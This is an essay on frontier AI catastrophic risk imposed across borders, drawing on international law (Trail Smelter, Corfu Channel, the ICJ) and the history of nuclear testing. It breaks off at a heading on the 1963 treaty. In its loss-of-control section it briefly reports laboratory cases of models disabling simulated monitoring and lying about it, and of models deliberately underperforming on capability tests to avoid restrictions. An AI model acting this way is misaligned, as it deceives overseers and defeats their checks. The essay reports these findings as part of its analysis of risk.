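# Catastrophic AI risk imposed across borders without global consent

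## How one country's accepted AI risk becomes everyone's

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, reason, program and operate a computer. Few firms can afford to build them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of these firms are in the United States and China. They and their governments decide how much testing a model needs, which safeguards it carries and when the public gets it. A serious enough mistake in one of those decisions could kill people in countries that had no part in making it.

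Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, up to human extinction. Lawmakers and researchers often use lower thresholds, which vary. California's state law SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Saeri, Graham and colleagues used a far higher threshold when they surveyed 272 experts, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A percentage given for "catastrophe" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which threshold its author used.

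Nobody can eliminate the risk of a powerful technology, so everyone who builds or permits one has a risk tolerance, the highest risk they will accept in exchange for the benefits they expect. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would let AI development continue as long as the chance of its ending in human extinction stays below 2%, partly because he hopes that advanced AI would save humanity from other dangers. His limit applies to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns that if each new model were allowed its own 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. (With independent risks, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*, which drops below one half at the 35th.) Developers choose their own limits. Under commitments from 2024, each company names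 the risks that it deems intolerable, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

Risk imposition is exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Häggström illustrates this with a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. If he had jumped without asking and landed safely, his passengers would still have grounds for complaint, even though nobody was hurt.

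### Three routes across a border

The first risk is misuse, and its worst case is a pandemic weapon. An attacker has to find a design, obtain materials, complete a series of laboratory steps and release the result. A model can help with the parts that require knowledge. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. How much models help in practice is uncertain. Early trials found that people using a model did little or no better than people using only the internet, but a later trial found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks. The need for equipment, regulated materials and practical skill still limits novices.

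The developer decides how strictly a model refuses dangerous requests and whether to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and publication makes the safeguards easier for users to remove. So a decision to release a model in one country can help an attacker in another cause a disease outbreak that spreads worldwide.

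Cyberattacks can spread across borders through shared software. Hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries run the same programs and rent space from the same cloud providers, so an attacker who finds one flaw can often use it against all of them. AI is good at finding such flaws. In a competition that DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran on real software, one system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without human help. They also left open whether attackers or defenders gain more, since defenders can use the same tools to find and patch flaws first. A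 cyberattack would have to knock out power, water or hospitals widely and for a long time to kill as many people as a pandemic, but it could pass California's $1 billion damage threshold much sooner.

Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, can happen without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud servers or critical infrastructure. Researchers have seen some of this behaviour in the laboratory. Models told to reach a goal at all costs have switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when told that high scores would bring restrictions. The review concluded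 that the systems of late 2025 could not bring about a loss of control, but also reported that the length of task an AI agent can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such conclusions quickly become outdated. A system that had copied itself onto rented machines in several countries would be beyond the reach of any single government, including the one that allowed its development.

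None of these three harms requires the model to be on sale in the country that suffers. A government that banned a foreign model from its market might spare its citizens some bad advice and fraud, but it would gain very little protection against a virus, malware written elsewhere, or a system that escaped from a laboratory before it went on sale.

### Contract, vote and law between states

People put up with many risks that others create, partly because they have some power over those who create them. The simplest form of this power is private agreement. A patient signs a form before surgery, a worker takes a dangerous job for higher pay, and either can refuse. People who use an AI model have a contract with its developer, but a farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot does not, and nobody has offered her money to accept a small chance of dying in an engineered pandemic. A developer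 could not easily make such an agreement with everyone, because requiring each person's consent would give everyone on Earth a veto. Compensation afterwards also fails if the damage is larger than any company could pay for.

When it is impossible to get each person's agreement, democracies let a majority decide for everyone. Voters who dislike a new power station can vote out the government that approved it. Frontier AI has begun to come under this kind of control, for example through California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which it defines to include all three routes: expert-level help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, which people in other countries might want covered.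 A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office or the state's attorney general may then pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments among the recipients.

People abroad can read the published frameworks, and they benefit if the law makes developers more careful. But they can't vote in California or US federal elections. If they think the rules are too weak, they can only ask their own government to raise the matter with the US government.

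Law between states starts from sovereignty, a state's right to govern its own territory without orders from other states. The host state invokes sovereignty to claim the freedom to permit what it likes at home, while other states invoke it to claim the right to be safe in their own territory. States limit one another's freedom by treaty, a written agreement that binds only those that join it. They are also subject to customary international law, whose rules bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

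Much of the vocabulary for dangerous activities comes from a draft that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) defines the state of origin as the state in whose territory, or under whose control, a hazardous activity takes place. An affected state is one whose people or territory the activity harms or endangers, and the two need not share a border. The draft covers risks with a high probability of significant harm and risks with a low probability of disastrous harm, and many people see frontier AI as the second kind. The state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm, or at least to minimise the risk. Lawyers call this sort of duty due diligence. It requires the state to take the care reasonably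 expected to prevent harm, but not to guarantee that none will occur, so a disaster can happen even when the state has met its duty.

The draft fits AI imperfectly because it applies to harm caused through an activity's physical consequences, which describes an explosion at a chemical plant better than a model's answer to a user's question. If the two states consult and fail to agree, the state of origin may still go ahead, as long as it takes the other state's interests into account. The United Nations page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, listed no treaty based on the draft, so its rules bind states only where they match customary law or some other agreement.

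If an affected state still believes the state of origin has been careless, the obvious place to take the dispute is the International Court of Justice in The Hague, the main court of the United Nations. Its 15 judges settle disputes between states, and their judgments bind the parties. According to the court's *The Court at a glance*, only states can appear in such cases. The farmer cannot sue there, and nobody can sue an AI company there, though a government may bring its own claim over a wrong that another state has done to one of its citizens.

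The judges also cannot hear a case until the states on both sides have accepted the court's jurisdiction, its power to decide the dispute. Two governments can sign a special agreement to submit a particular dispute. A treaty can contain a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the court, as more than 300 do. Or a state can declare in advance that it accepts the court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has made the same declaration, with any exceptions it chooses. Iceland made such a declaration in February 2026, and *International Law in Brief* (2026), a bulletin of the American Society of International Law, put the total at 75 states.

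The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, do not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* includes the October 1985 notice by which the United States ended its declaration. It also records that in December 1972 the government in Beijing refused to recognise the declaration that the previous Chinese government had made in 1946. A claim against either country would therefore need that country's consent or a treaty clause that gives the court jurisdiction over the dispute. Authorised UN bodies can also ask the court for an advisory opinion on the law, which, unlike a judgment, is not binding.

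### Too high, unfairly shared, or never asked

Critics of frontier AI often complain together that the risk is too high, that its benefits and burdens are unfairly shared, and that nobody asked the people exposed to it. Answering one of these complaints doesn't answer the others. A taxi driver who cuts the chance of a crash from 1% to one in a million has dealt with the size of the risk. If he also lowers the fare, he has shared the gain, but he still hasn't asked his passenger whether they accept the risk that remains.

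Whether the risk is too high depends on how large it is, which people disagree about widely. Some experts think extinction through loss of control is plausible. Bengio and colleagues report that others expect AI systems never to have the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Their own panel, in late 2025, gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and organisations carried on as they were. That figure is an average of expert beliefs, and catastrophic harm here includes a $100 billion loss with no deaths. Häggström puts the risk of extinction itself in double digits.

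Someone whose estimate is at the low end of this range can reasonably think the risk is worth taking for the sake of medicine, growth and protection from other dangers. But a low probability alone does not make the risk acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, which is a lot for one product, although Häggström himself is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

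People could all agree that the gamble is good for the world in total and still object to how its risks and benefits are shared. Saeri's panel judged AI users and the wider affected public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers, governments and regulators the most responsible for dealing with them. The people who would suffer most from a lack of caution are mostly not the ones who would have to make sacrifices for it. Cheap access to the models or a share of the profits would partly answer this objection, but would not change the chance of disaster.

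At an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a few countries". After the summit, Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African columnist, wrote about consent in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*. He relies on a 20% chance of human extinction that the heads of AI companies supposedly believe in, a figure he takes from someone else's remarks on a podcast. He doesn't need the figure to object to the lack of consent, because a surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation was safe and went well.

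The complaint about consent applies only to risks that are more than trivial. Crossing a street has some vanishingly small chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as Häggström points out, and nobody has to ask the world's permission to do that. But one can think that frontier AI is well past that point without deciding whether the risk is 3% or 30%, and a person who considers the risk well worth taking can still hold that its creators owed everyone else a say. Conversely, if every country voted to accept a 10% chance of extinction, that would settle the complaint without reducing the risk.

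## The Trail Smelter arbitration and the no-harm principle

The no-harm principle forbids a state to let activities under its control cause significant damage to other states. Lawyers usually trace it to the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which an international tribunal ruled in 1938 and 1941 on smoke from a Canadian smelter. The damage was local and the sums were small, but the tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution.

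The smelter stood at Trail, British Columbia, in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles north of the US border. A private firm, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, had run it since 1906. The zinc and lead ores contained sulphur, which went up the chimneys as sulphur dioxide, a gas that injures plants. In 1925 and 1927 the company put up two stacks 409 feet high and greatly increased its output. Its sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. The gas drifted down the valley into Stevens County, Washington, where it cut crop yields and killed trees.

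These figures come from the tribunal's two awards, which Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case* (1952) reproduces. The United States said that the taller stacks had carried the fumes further and widened the area of damage. Canada denied this. The tribunal recorded the disagreement without settling it, but found that gas from the stacks entered the upper air currents and moved down the valley in a fairly continuous stream.

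### Settlements, a commission and a treaty

J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that its fumes had done damage and paid a number of farmers. These private settlements stopped after August 1928, when residents formed a Citizens' Protective Association whose members could not settle without the written consent of most of its board.

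The company might instead have bought the right to pollute. Before it closed in 1921, a smaller smelter at Northport, on the American side, had bought "smoke easements", rights to send smoke over someone's land, from 50 owners. But some people argued that Washington law barred a Canadian corporation from acquiring such rights, and the tribunal never ruled on the point. The farmers could not easily sue in British Columbia, because Canadian courts followed an English rule, confirmed by the House of Lords in 1893, against hearing claims for damage to land abroad.

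The US government took up the matter in June 1927. In August 1928 the two governments referred it to the International Joint Commission, which they had set up under a 1909 treaty on boundary waters. In a unanimous report in February 1931, its six commissioners put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000, according to the commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), and recommended that the company cut its fumes until they did no damage in the United States. The company was already spending more than $10 million on plants that would turn about 35% of the sulphur into acid.

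The US government would not accept the commissioners' definition of damage. Under it, the company would have to pay for occasional damage from air pockets or unusual weather, but would not have to cut emissions to prevent it. The commissioners also rejected claims for Northport businesses' lost trade and the county's lost taxes as too remote. Their report was not binding, and in February 1933 the US government complained to Canada that the damage was continuing.

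The two governments signed a convention in Ottawa on 15 April 1935, and the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) prints it in full. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 for the years before 1932. A tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman would decide whether the smelter had caused damage in Washington from 1932 onward and what Canada owed for it. If it had, the tribunal would also decide whether the smelter must refrain from causing more, what measures it should adopt, and what compensation was due as a result of those decisions.

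### Less than 4% of the claim

The United States asked for about $2.1 million, including interest. On 16 April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the period from January 1932 to October 1937. Of this, $16,000 was for timber and the rest was for farms and other land.

Most of the claim failed for lack of proof. American experts blamed sulphur dioxide for the poor state of the conifers, while Canadian experts blamed insects, drought, logging and fire. Neither government had surveyed the timber at the start of 1932, when the claim period began, so nobody knew exactly what had been standing then. The tribunal would estimate the amount of a loss once satisfied that the fumes had caused it, but it would not presume the cause, so it awarded nothing for livestock or for property in Northport.

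The United States also claimed damages for the violation of its sovereignty, but the only loss it listed for this was the cost of its own investigations. The tribunal refused to award these costs in 1938 and again in 1941. A state that suspected its neighbour of harming it therefore had to gather expensive scientific evidence and could not recover the cost even if it won.

The tribunal thought it knew too little to set permanent rules for the smelter, so it ordered a trial period until October 1940. In its final award, on 11 March 1941, it found no proof of damage since October 1937 and ordered no further payment. The award is famous for its answer to the second question, on whether the smelter had to refrain from causing damage in future.

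### What the tribunal held in 1941

The tribunal held that, under both international law and US law, "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that injures another state by fumes. The word "permit" extends the rule to governments that merely tolerate a harmful plant owned by someone else. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct even though the smelter was a private business, and said that the Canadian government had to ensure that this conduct met Canada's obligations.

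The injury had to be to another state's territory or to "the properties or persons therein". That covers crops, buildings and people's lungs, but not the open sea or the atmosphere as a whole. The holding also does not mention exposing a neighbour to a risk of injury.

The principle also applies only when the case is "of serious consequence", so states must tolerate minor nuisances from each other. The complaining state must establish the injury by "clear and convincing evidence", which in American law is a stricter test than showing that it is more likely than not.

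The tribunal held the smelter to a stricter standard than this general rule. As long as conditions in the valley stayed the same, the smelter had to avoid causing any damage in Washington for which one private person could recover from another in an American court. If damage still occurred, compensation would be due once the two governments had arranged how to handle claims, even if the company had obeyed every operating rule. A due diligence standard is less strict because it requires only proper care.

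### Borrowing from disputes between American states

The tribunal found no international decision on air pollution, or on water pollution, the nearest analogy. But the US Supreme Court had decided several pollution disputes between American states, which keep many of a country's powers over their own land. The tribunal thought it reasonable to follow those decisions where no international rule contradicted them. The convention also required the tribunal to apply both American and international law, and Canada had said in 1934 that it would be satisfied with American principles.

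*Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907) was the closest match. Two copper companies in Tennessee were sending sulphur fumes over Georgia's forests and crops. Georgia asked Tennessee for help, got none, and sued the companies. The Supreme Court left it to each state to decide whether "its mountains shall be stripped of their forests". Georgia could insist that the fumes stop rather than accept money, even if this hurt its own citizens more than it helped them. The ruling comes close to a principle that the people exposed are owed a choice as well as a payment. But when the court later issued an order against one of the companies, it required only enough to "diminish materially" the probability of damage.

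The two conditions in the 1941 holding resemble the tests in cases the complaining state lost. When Missouri sued Illinois over sewage in a river that flowed into the Mississippi, the court required the harm to be serious and fully proved, and noted that Missouri did the same thing itself. New York failed to stop a New Jersey sewage scheme because equally reliable experts disagreed about its effects on New York Bay. A rule built on such cases favours the polluter whenever the science is unsettled.

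The tribunal also cited a Swiss case about danger rather than damage. The canton of Solothurn complained that a shooting range in neighbouring Aargau endangered its territory. Switzerland's federal court stopped the shooting, then let it resume after safety works, although some risk remained. The court said that Solothurn went too far in demanding that all danger be removed, and that ranges near a cantonal border needed no more precautions than ranges in the interior. This rule protects neighbours only as well as a government protects its own people, so it does little for them if that government accepts a great deal of risk at home.

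### Running the smelter by the weather

Two scientists, Reginald Dean and Robert Swain, supervised the trial period. Their staff tracked the smoke with balloons, aeroplanes and automatic gas recorders. On calm summer nights it collected in a layer high above the valley floor. When the morning sun warmed the ground, the air mixed and the gas reached the ground at nearly the same time in places many miles apart. A recorder near the smelter could therefore give farmers downstream little or no warning, and the only effective protection was to release less gas before dawn.

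Based on these findings, the tribunal's permanent rules of 1941 set hourly emission limits that depended on the season, time of day, wind and turbulence. The United Nations text gives a range from zero, around dawn in still air with an unfavourable wind, to 11 tons of sulphur an hour in the best conditions. In rain or snow, the company had to cut emissions by two tons an hour. If the recorder at Columbia Gardens, about halfway to the border, showed 0.3 parts per million for 40 minutes in the growing season and the wind was unfavourable, the company had to cut emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them until the reading fell if turbulence was bad.

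The company had to send both governments a monthly summary of its sulphur figures and let inspectors from either country into the plant. From 1943 either government could ask for a change in the rules. If the other refused, each would appoint a scientist, with a third to break a deadlock, and their decision would be final. The tribunal rejected an American proposal for automatic payments whenever readings passed a set level, because it thought they would restrict the smelter unnecessarily.

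New equipment accounted for much of the reduction in emissions. By 1940 the smelter was capturing about 70% of the sulphur dioxide it produced and emitting less than 4,000 tons of sulphur a month. Emissions had been even lower in 1932, partly because of the Depression, but had doubled by 1935 as business recovered. The rules were much less burdensome than a ban because the company could keep smelting on a large scale and sell products made from what it captured.

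### From fumes to a general rule

Canada did not dispute that a state has a duty to protect others from harm that starts on its territory. It could have borrowed an argument that the United States had used 40 years earlier. In 1895, when Mexico complained that American farmers upstream were draining the Rio Grande, Attorney General Judson Harmon advised that international law put no obligation on the United States, because a state's sovereignty over its own territory was absolute. This became known as the Harmon Doctrine. The United States compromised in a 1906 treaty, promising Mexico a yearly supply of water while still denying that it owed any.

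In the Trail Smelter case, the United States was the injured state. The tribunal remarked that the positions could easily be reversed, with an American company injuring Canadians, so both countries had an interest in fair compensation and in the rejection of unfounded claims. A state that expects to cause cross-border harm but never suffer it has less reason to take that view.

The principle soon arose in a case unrelated to pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The explosions killed 44 people and injured 42, according to the British claim in the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949). Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it had known of the minefield and warned no one. The vote was 11 to 5, according to the summary in the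 International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

The court based its decision partly on every state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights, as quoted in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016). This duty is broader than the Trail holding because it covers any violation of rights, but narrower because the state must know about the acts. The court was also more flexible about proof. It inferred Albania's knowledge from indirect evidence, since a foreign state has little freedom to investigate on territory that another state controls.

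Governments took up the idea at the UN's environmental conference in Stockholm in 1972. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration confirms each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources under its own environmental policies. It also makes states responsible for ensuring that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction, such as the high seas. The Trail Smelter tribunal's rule covered only injury by fumes and required serious consequences and clear and convincing evidence. Principle 21 contains none of these limits. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeats the text almost word for word, but changes "environmental policies" to "environmental and developmental policies", which poorer countries had wanted.

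Neither declaration was a treaty, but the International Court of Justice gave the rule firmer standing in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court said that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control respect "the environment of other States or of areas beyond national ...", and that this obligation is now part of international law. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023) lists three later judgments that reaffirm it, from 1997, 2010 and 2015. But the rule may settle little by itself. In the 1996 opinion, the court concluded that states must take environmental damage into account, but not that environmental law specifically prohibits the use of nuclear weapons.

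### How much the award can carry

The tribunal could rule only because Canada had consented to arbitration. Canada had also agreed that the tribunal could apply United States law, and had promised to comply with the decision. Few governments agree to this much, and the 1941 award provides no way to compel an unwilling government to arbitrate.

The facts were also unusually simple. By the 1930s there was one large source of sulphur dioxide, a few miles from the border, and scientists could measure its gas on both sides. Even so, the tribunal could not determine how much of the forest's failure to regrow was due to fumes rather than fire or logging. With dozens of polluters in several countries, the requirement of clear and convincing evidence would have been much harder to meet.

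The Trail Smelter award is hard to apply to frontier AI mainly because it dealt with damage that had already happened and could be compensated with money. The convention allowed the tribunal to restrain the smelter only if it first found that the smelter had caused damage since 1932. The tribunal could then spend nearly three years adjusting the rules while risking only some damage to alfalfa. This approach would not work for a disaster that happens once and leaves nobody to compensate. Later courts have had to develop separate duties that arise before any harm occurs.

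Some scholars think lawyers have made too much of Trail Smelter. Karin Mickelson argued in 1993 that lawyers cite the tribunal's general statement without the circumstances that produced it. Alfred Rubin pointed out in 1971 that the tribunal treated damage as a loss of money rather than as harm to the land itself. There are similar doubts about Corfu Channel. Karine Bannelier's chapter on its place in environmental law, in a Routledge collection on the judgment, is titled "Foundational Judgment or Constructive Myth?"

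These criticisms of the Trail award are fair, but they weaken the rule much less because it no longer depends on the award. States endorsed the rule in 1972 and 1992, and the International Court of Justice has applied or restated it in disputes unrelated to smelters. Brunnée and Schrijver call it "the central rule of international environmental law". They also find little concrete state practice on harm to areas outside any country, where governments have mostly relied on treaties. The rule is well established for damage by one state to another's environment, but much less developed for damage to something everyone shares.

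In 2004, Joseph Pakootas and Donald Michel, members of the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation in Washington, sued the Trail smelter's owner, then called Teck Cominco. They relied on the US law on cleaning up hazardous waste, not on a treaty or an international tribunal. The smelter had for decades dumped slag, the glassy waste from smelting, into the Columbia River. The United States had raised the slag in the 1930s, but the arbitration tribunal received no evidence on which it could make a finding. Canada objected to the new suit, but in *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco* (2006) a federal appeals court let it go ahead because the slag was leaking toxic metals on American soil. A court later found the company liable, and it had to pay the tribes more than $8 million in costs. In 2016 the same appeals court held that the clean-up law did not cover the plaintiffs' claim for pollution that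 had crossed the border through the air.

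## Nuclear weapons tests and the people exposed to them

Nuclear weapons tests affected a far larger area than the Trail smelter, which harmed farms within a few miles of one border. Between 1945 and 1980, five states exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, spreading radioactive material over the whole world. Almost none of the people who took in this material had any say in the tests.

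### Trinity and the atmosphere

In the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert. Some of the project's physicists had worried that the heat might start nuclear fusion in the surrounding air, joining light atomic nuclei and releasing energy. If that energy had heated the nearby air enough to start more fusion, the reaction could have spread through the whole atmosphere and ended life on Earth.

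This kind of burning can spread through air only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Colliding nitrogen nuclei can fuse and heat the air, but hot electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the gains and losses in a report of August 1946, assuming the most dangerous values where they lacked measurements, and found that the losses were larger at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses exceeded gains by a factor of about 1.6. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel with perfect efficiency,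 while the Trinity bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium.

The three physicists allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might keep burning in some less simple way. They thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might disastrously contaminate the atmosphere.

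This report came 13 months after the Trinity test, but Häggström writes as if the people in charge had it beforehand. He calls Trinity the one striking predecessor to the gamble that AI companies are taking. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an unpublished report in 1943, and the physicists at Trinity were confident enough to joke about the danger. But James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

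Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. He told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem during the war, denied that anyone had ever calculated such a probability and said ignition was impossible. The 1946 report contains no probability either. Compton's figure is therefore better evidence of how much risk he would accept than of how likely ignition was.

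The doubt did not go away at once. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that atomic bombs seemed "extremely unlikely" to ignite the air or the sea. In March 1946, before an underwater test at Bikini Atoll, the physicist Percy Bridgman complained that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. A 1979 study finally ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

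The fear was groundless, but a handful of people had accepted the remaining doubt on behalf of everyone else. Wartime secrecy gave them an excuse for not consulting the world, but it also kept outside physicists from checking their reasoning. Häggström compares their decision with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. That release followed a technical report that found the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, and called for further research. Unlike AI developers, the physicists understood the forces involved well enough to make worst-case assumptions and still get a reassuring answer.

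### Castle Bravo

Contamination proved to be the real danger. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (March 1947), Frederick Reines estimated for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the world's air.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. Some of the best nuclear physicists in the world had designed it. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, they expected a yield of five to six megatons and got about 15. (A megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT.) They had expected one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, to feed the explosion, but the more common lithium-7 fed it too.

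Radioactive coral dust from the 1954 Castle Bravo test fell on 20 of the 22 atolls in the Marshall Islands. The US military evacuated its own men from the northern atolls before it helped the islanders, who suffered burns, nausea and hair loss. On Rongelap, people drank water that the dust had fallen into because nobody had told them not to. The dust also reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, which was outside the zone that the United States had declared dangerous. One of the crew died that September. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* includes embassy telegrams from Tokyo on the damage to relations with Japan.

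According to the National Security Archive, the US National Cancer Institute later estimated that the tests had caused up to 1.6% of all cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970, but up to 55% among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

### The Marshallese petition

The United States governed the Marshall Islands as a trust territory under the supervision of the UN Trusteeship Council. On 20 April 1954, 111 Marshallese, including the schools superintendent Dwight Heine, petitioned the UN to stop the nuclear tests at once. If the UN judged the tests "absolutely necessary for the eventual well being of all the people of this world", they asked for evacuation before each explosion, safety instruction, medical training and payment for lost homes. The petitioners were willing to discuss bearing a risk for the benefit of others, but they wanted somebody other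 than the United States to judge whether it was necessary.

The U.S. State Department's *Marshallese Petition* shows that the US government drafted a statement that it "greatly regrets" the effects on the islanders, but the tests continued. Benjamin Gerig reported the voting to a State Department colleague in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*. India wanted to ask the International Court of Justice whether tests in a trust territory were legal. The council rejected India's draft and a Soviet one, and adopted a text from Belgium, France and Britain by nine votes to three. Two of the text's sponsors had nuclear ambitions, and the United States voted on a complaint against itself. Australia and New Zealand voted with the majority, 19 years before they took France to court over fallout.

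A minister told the UK Parliament that the council had recommended that the United States take all possible precautions, and that the US government had accepted this (*Marshall Islands*). The court never received India's question. The Marshallese petitioned again in 1956, but the United States kept testing in the islands until 1958, by which time it had set off 67 explosions there.

American officials had promised that people displaced by the tests would suffer no financial loss. The Rongelap community went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated. The United States paid Japan $2 million in 1955 without admitting liability. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, it provided $150 million to settle all Marshallese claims. A tribunal created under that agreement awarded more than $2 billion for illness and damaged land, but the money ran out and most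 of the awards are still unpaid. The petitioners had written, "Take away their land and their spirits go also," and even full payment would have been a poor substitute for asking people's consent before the tests.

### How fallout spread, and how many it killed

An explosion near the ground sucks up soil or coral and mixes it with radioactive material. The heavy particles fall within hours, mostly within a few hundred kilometres, as they did on Rongelap. A large bomb also lifts fine particles into the stratosphere, above the weather, where winds carry them around the globe. They come down over months or years, mostly in rain. Iodine-131 decays within weeks, but it reaches children quickly through milk and collects in the thyroid gland. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, and the body stores it in bones and teeth because it resembles calcium. Carbon-14 lasts for thousands of years.

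In 1955 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee to study these exposures. The committee later estimated that the average dose worldwide from the tests peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts a year. (The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for its likely harm to the body.) Natural sources give a person about 2.4 millisieverts a year. People on Rongelap received well over 1,000 millisieverts within days.

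Nobody can count the deaths from global fallout directly, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other cancer. Researchers instead estimate them by adding up everyone's doses and multiplying by a risk per unit of dose. That risk comes largely from studies of people who received much higher doses, such as survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1963, a dose of 0.1 millisieverts to each of 3.2 billion people added up to 320,000 person-sieverts. At the commonly used rate of one fatal cancer per 20 person-sieverts, that year's exposure would eventually kill 16,000 people.

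Estimates of cancer deaths from test fallout vary greatly with the population and period covered. A US government study completed in 2005 estimated that fallout would eventually cause about 11,000 cancer deaths among Americans. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, estimated in 1991 that it would cause 430,000 cancer deaths worldwide by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. Much of the difference comes from counting the whole world and including thousands of years of tiny doses from carbon-14.

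All of these estimates assume that risk is proportional to dose, down to zero. If very small doses do no harm, the true toll is much lower. The UN committee now advises against predicting deaths by multiplying very low doses by huge populations. The official American estimate is the safer of the two to rely on, but it leaves out most of the people exposed. Even someone who believed the 2.4 million figure could not have named one person in Australia or Malawi whom global fallout had killed. A tribunal following Trail Smelter's standard of proof would probably have wanted an identifiable victim.

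### The treaty of 1963

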